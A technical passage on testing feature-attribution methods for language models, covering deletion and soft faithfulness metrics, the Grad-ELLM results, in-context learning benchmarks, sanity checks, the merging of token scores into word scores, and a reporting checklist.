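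The two measures can disagree when a prompt repeats its evidence. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, each one is sufficient but neither is necessary. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) therefore describes a partial input that reproduces the prediction as sufficient, "but perhaps not necessary". The paper also reports that 17.6% of the tokens in one set of news summaries hardly depended on the article. For example, the model wrote "Khan" after "Sadiq" with or without the article. Deleting words from the article can't separate good scores from bad ones for such tokens, so the test should use outputs that depend on the prompt.

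Deletion curves test only the ranking of the words, while infidelity also tests the size of their scores. It removes random sets of words, compares the sum of their scores with the drop in the target, and averages the squared differences. For example, "unhelpful" and "waiter" have scores that sum to 1.6, but removing both lowers the logit by 1.8, so the squared error is 0.04. This test suits signed scores on the scale of the target. For unsigned scores, the analyst should measure the size of the change in the target, since removing a high-scoring word may raise it.

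### Why these tests favour methods that delete text

With $k = 1$, comprehensiveness is the same measurement as a leave-one-out score. If both use the same mask, no other method can beat leave-one-out at the first step, because leave-one-out picks the word with the largest drop. Other methods can do better at later steps, where words interact, but leave-one-out still has an advantage, and that advantage is only weak evidence that deletion is a good way to explain the model.

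Huang and Chan make a similar point about value zeroing, which they expect in theory to set the upper limit in deletion tests that measure changes in probability. Shilpika and colleagues score a token by comparing the reply's probability with its average probability when that token is replaced by possible alternatives. They also test the scores by replacing tokens, which may have helped their method do better than five others, or come close, in most cases. They used only seven prompts and models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

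Testing the scores with a different kind of change to the prompt than the one used to compute them reduces this advantage. For example, an analyst who computed the scores with mask tokens can test them by replacing words in the prompt with other natural words.

Deletion tests can also favour a merging rule that ranks long words first. "Unhelpful" is one word out of five but three tokens out of seven, so removing it takes away a large part of the prompt. It is fairer to plot the curve against the share of tokens removed, or to compare it with random removals of words with the same number of tokens.

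Unnatural inputs are a further problem. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues in which a method could appear faithful entirely because the model handles such inputs poorly. Retraining the model without the top-scoring features avoids this, but it takes far too much compute for a large language model. A model trained on masked text, like the one Madsen and colleagues built, is better suited to a deletion test than an ordinary decoder.

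### Soft tests and the amount of text they keep

Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, proposed a gentler test that treats each score as a probability. The scores $s_i$ must lie between 0 and 1. The test keeps the embedding of token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. It then measures how far the model's predicted distribution has moved from $P$ to $P'$ with the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 1:

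$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{v \in V} \Big(\sqrt{P(v)} - \sqrt{P'(v)}\Big)^2}.$$

Let $H_0$ be the distance when all embeddings are zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when the test keeps tokens with probability $s_i$, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when it keeps them with probability $1 - s_i$. The two measures are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

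Higher values are better for both. Soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1 if a partly blank prompt changes the prediction more than a fully blank one.

In their January 2026 paper, Huang and Chan showed that these measures favour methods with larger average scores. Such methods keep more of the text in the sufficiency test and remove more of it in the comprehensiveness test. The next table shows the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews.

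| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores beat every established method on soft sufficiency, simply because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods did.

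Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, which they choose so that the average score equals a fixed number $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The second method's scores are the squares of the first's, so they rank the tokens identically, but their average is 0.3 instead of 0.5. For $\pi = 0.5$, the correction leaves the first set unchanged and takes the square root of each score in the second, so both methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

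The correction leaves some problems unsolved. A score of exactly zero stays zero under any positive power, so if a method gives zero to 60% of the tokens, its scores can't average 0.5. Signed scores must be converted to the range from 0 to 1 before the test. The blanked embeddings are still unnatural inputs, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

The finding also weakens the earlier evidence for ReAGent, which came from the uncorrected measures. On both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, ReAGent had a lower average soft sufficiency in the corrected test than every method except random scores. However, Huang and Chan limited the number of replacement rounds to save time, so the full version of ReAGent might have done better.

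### Grad-ELLM and its results

Huang and Chan also introduced Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. For each layer, it takes the gradient $w$ of the chosen logit with respect to the output of the attention block at the last position. The score of token $i$ in that layer is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0, \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{i,c}\Big).$$

The vector $v_i$ is the token's value vector, and $c$ indexes its entries. The weight $\lambda_i$ measures how well the token's key matches the query, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It replaces the softmax attention weight, which tends to concentrate on very few tokens. The method then combines the scores from several layers. It sets negative contributions to zero, so it can't show that a token counted against the output. It takes 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients and 45.2 for value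 zeroing.

On the corrected comprehensiveness test, Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets for both smaller models. It averaged 0.919 on one, compared with 0.779 for random scores, and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.499. The 0.919 average depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions where most results were around 2. Without BoolQ, attention weights and value zeroing would both have beaten Grad-ELLM on that model (0.57 each against 0.55). No method clearly led on corrected sufficiency. The next table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 70B.

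| Method | Corrected soft sufficiency | Corrected soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Every method beat random scores on sufficiency, but gradient × input and integrated gradients did slightly worse than random on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM's lead over raw attention weights was tiny. Its results are probably too favourable, because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each dataset and model using the same measures they report. On the smaller models, most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. This may be because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important tokens badly.

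In ordinary deletion tests on the same smaller models, different methods did best. Huang and Chan removed 5% of the tokens at a time and measured how often the predicted label changed. Value zeroing did best on Llama (0.286, against 0.231 for random scores) and attention weights did best on Mistral (0.302 against 0.238). Grad-ELLM came second on Llama and third on Mistral. Huang and Chan think its scores are so evenly spread that small errors can easily swap two tokens, which makes it poorly suited to tests that depend on the exact order.

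### Finding the decisive example in a prompt

A more direct test uses a prompt in which the analyst knows what the answer should depend on. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, built such prompts for in-context learning, where a model works out a rule from examples in the prompt. In one prompt, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" fit two rules, adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. A third example, "vvv → vvvvv", fits only the rule of adding two. The model must then complete "i →", and only the third example shows that the answer is "iii" instead of "ii".

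Five tasks had this form, and a sixth only required the model to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. Ye and colleagues created 360 questions per task and tested six Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on the tasks and discarded questions that a model got wrong. An attribution method succeeded if it gave the decisive example the highest score. With ten examples, this would happen by chance 10% of the time. For most methods, the target was the contrast between the correct answer and the answer under the other rule.

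Erasure, which blocks attention to a whole example, generally did best. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours it, because the correct answer is supposed to depend on that example being present. Among the gradient methods, the L1 norm of the plain gradient usually came first and integrated gradients last. Using padding instead of zero vectors as the baseline made integrated gradients even worse on Gemma 2 2B. Three tasks about verbs, articles and capital letters were hard for every method.

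Erasure often missed the decisive example because Gemma 2 2B had a default rule. The next table shows how often the model answered correctly without that example, and how often erasure ranked the example first when it was present.

| Possible rules | Correct without the example, first rule | Correct without the example, second rule | Erasure ranks the example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy the letter at a fixed position, or copy the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
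| verb ends in "-ing", or sentence starts with "The" | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| contains an adjective, or is in title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In the top two rows, the model nearly always assumed the first rule. That rule was correct for half the questions, and on those the decisive example changed little, so erasure found it only about half the time. Arguably erasure was right and the benchmark was wrong, because the model would have given the same answer without the example. The third row fits this explanation, since the model had no firm default and the example helped under both rules, but the last row fits it less well.

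Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. When asked which example had helped most, larger models answered more accurately than smaller ones, especially on the lookup task. With 50 or 100 examples in the prompt instead of ten, gradient methods kept their accuracy or improved, while the models' own answers became less reliable. A method that works on a small model or a short prompt may therefore not work as well on a large model or a long prompt.

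Ye and colleagues normally added up the token scores in each example. Taking the maximum instead didn't change the overall pattern. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in an example and scoring the average as a single unit also made little difference, except for gradient × input on one task. These results don't settle how to merge token scores into word scores, because the examples in one prompt often have similar lengths, while one word may have four times as many tokens as another.

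The merging rule mattered more when the units differed greatly in length. In one experiment, Gemma 2 27B reasoned step by step before answering. With integrated gradients, the reasoning received 42.9% of the total score when Ye and colleagues summed the token scores in each unit, but 7.5% when they took the highest token score instead. The reasoning was probably much longer than any single example, so summing gave it more weight. All the methods did badly in this experiment, ranking the decisive example first in 9% to 15% of cases. Erasure assigned 82% of the score to the reasoning, which may already have contained the information from the decisive example.

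### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues found that different methods often rank the same tokens differently. Sarpong and Commey also report that Tomsett and colleagues showed that the method ranked highest on one test of these methods often ranks lowest on another. An analyst therefore can't settle a disagreement between methods by choosing the one with the best published result.

Many disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking the following points in order:

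1. Both methods explain the same target and score the same units.
2. They treat missing information in the same way, with matching baselines or replacements.
3. Neither result changes much with more integration steps or random samples.
4. If the methods still disagree after these checks, the disagreement is real and belongs in the report.

For word scores, the second method must also use the same merging rule. Otherwise, a difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients might come from summing token scores in one and averaging them in the other. Small differences can also come from the hardware. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities can vary between GPU runs on identical text. Running the unchanged prompt several times shows how large this variation is, and scores smaller than the variation are not meaningful.

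### Randomised models and an impossibility theorem

Sarpong and Commey recommend a sanity check from Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the scores again. If the scores barely change, they can't reflect what the model learned. Guided backpropagation fails this kind of check. Another version trains the model on shuffled labels, which is impractical for a large language model.

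Passing the check is necessary but proves little, because even meaningless scores will pass if they change with the weights. The merging rule can also affect the result. If an analyst adds up absolute values, words with many tokens will score high in both the trained and the random model, so the two sets of word scores will look similar. It is better to run the check on token scores before merging them.

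Sarpong and Commey also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. In their summary, no attribution method can satisfy linearity, completeness and a criterion resembling faithfulness all at once. An example with a single input shows where the conflict comes from. Take a baseline of 0, an actual input of 1, and the functions

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

Both functions rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1, so the score can't show whether a small increase in the input will raise or lower the output.

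The example works only because $g$ can bend between the two points. If the model were linear, the score and the baseline would determine the slope. Neural networks can bend in this way, so the problem applies to them. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both linear and complete attribution methods.

Some of these scores are still useful. The score of 1 correctly measures the change from the baseline for both functions and is misleading only as a prediction about small changes. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but the scores for a particular model and prompt may still be accurate. It also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties, such as the norm of the plain gradient, although this isn't evidence that those methods are better. Running the model can still answer a specific question. For example, evaluating $g$ at 1.01 gives about 0.99, which shows directly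 that the function falls.

### Human highlights and eye movements

Some studies compare scores with the words people highlighted, or with how long readers looked at each word. Both comparisons measure only plausibility, because the data describe people, not the model. If a model relies on a stray formatting mark, a faithful method should rank that mark first, and its scores will then agree poorly with the human data.

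Word scores made by adding up absolute token scores could agree with eye movements even if the token scores were random. Readers tend to look longer at long and rare words, and these words also tend to get higher sums because tokenizers split them into the most pieces. Planted shortcuts are a better test, because the experimenter has made sure that the model relies on them.

### Checks on the merging step

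The following checks apply to any attribution method, and most of them need no further runs of the model.

The `merge_scores` function shown earlier stops if the signed total changes or if the tokens don't cover the text. Other software may not make these checks, so the analyst should add them. A changed total means the program has lost a token, counted one twice or used a rule other than the signed sum. Printing the words with the most tokens also helps, since merging errors tend to show up there.

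**Token counts.** Over many prompts, the analyst can compute the rank correlation between the size of a word's score and its number of tokens. A clear positive correlation suggests a length effect but doesn't prove one, because rare words tend to have more tokens and may really matter more.

Splitting a word into tokens can also lower its score. Shilpika and colleagues found that the label "Question" in a prompt received a high score as a single token, while "Passage", which the tokenizers split in two, scored lower. Their method averages over replacements that fit the context, so a piece will score close to zero if the other piece makes it predictable. Scoring the whole word at once avoids this.

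Shuffling the token scores within the prompt and merging them again shows how the merging rule ranks words when the scores carry no real evidence. In the waiter example, "un" has the highest token score, 1.4. After a shuffle, whichever word receives this score ranks first under the signed sum. "Unhelpful" has three of the seven tokens, so it ranks first in three out of seven shuffles on average, while each of the other words ranks first in one out of seven. A first place for "unhelpful" is therefore weaker evidence that the word matters than a first place for "waiter".

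To check how much the word scores depend on the merging rule, the analyst can merge the same token scores with a second rule and compute the rank correlation between the two results. In the example, switching from the signed sum to the signed mean lowers "unhelpful" from 1.1 to 0.37 and puts "waiter" first, yet the rank correlation is still 0.89. In a long prompt, most words are single tokens and keep their scores under either rule, so the correlation will be high almost regardless of how the scores of the split words change. Comparing the top few words and checking the split words separately shows the effect of the rule more clearly.

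### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No words merge | the program looks for the wrong boundary marker, such as "▁" with a Llama 3 tokenizer | match tokens to words by character spans |
| Whole sentences merge | the language has no spaces, or markers are missing | use a word segmenter |
| Long words are always on top | the rule adds up absolute values or norms | use signed sums, shuffle the token scores, or score whole words |
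| A word scores near zero although its tokens have large scores | positive and negative scores cancel | show the token scores and remove the whole word to check its effect |
| All words score near zero | the probability is close to 1, or the prompt repeats its evidence | use log-odds or a logit difference, and remove the repeated parts together |
| The first token dominates | a beginning-of-text token has joined the first word, or the method favours early positions, as rollout does | score special tokens separately and compare several methods |
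| The last token dominates | nearby words determine the grammar of the next one | contrast the output with a foil of the same grammatical form |
| Every output gives the same ranking | the scores mostly reflect the input words, such as the length of their embeddings | try another target and a model with random weights |
| Signed scores don't add up to the change in the target | there are too few integration steps, or the software has rescaled the scores | increase the steps and turn off the scaling |

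### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which they offer as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. A version for word scores would include these items:

- the model and its version, the full prompt and reply, whether the model wrote the reply itself, and the target
- the tokenizer, the definition of a word, and the treatment of punctuation, special tokens and the chat template
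- the baseline, mask or replacement that represents missing information
- the attribution method and the path or sampling scheme it uses
- the rules for reducing, merging and combining scores, their order, and any absolute values, scaling or clipping before display
- the properties that the final word scores still have, above all whether they add up to the change in the target
- the number of integration steps or samples, the random seeds, the completeness gap and the variation between runs
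- the result of a sanity check with random weights
- at least one faithfulness test with a random order for comparison, the kind of removal it used, and one measure of how stable the scores are under small changes to the input
- the errors that are likely in this setting, such as repeated evidence in the prompt or a large share of split words
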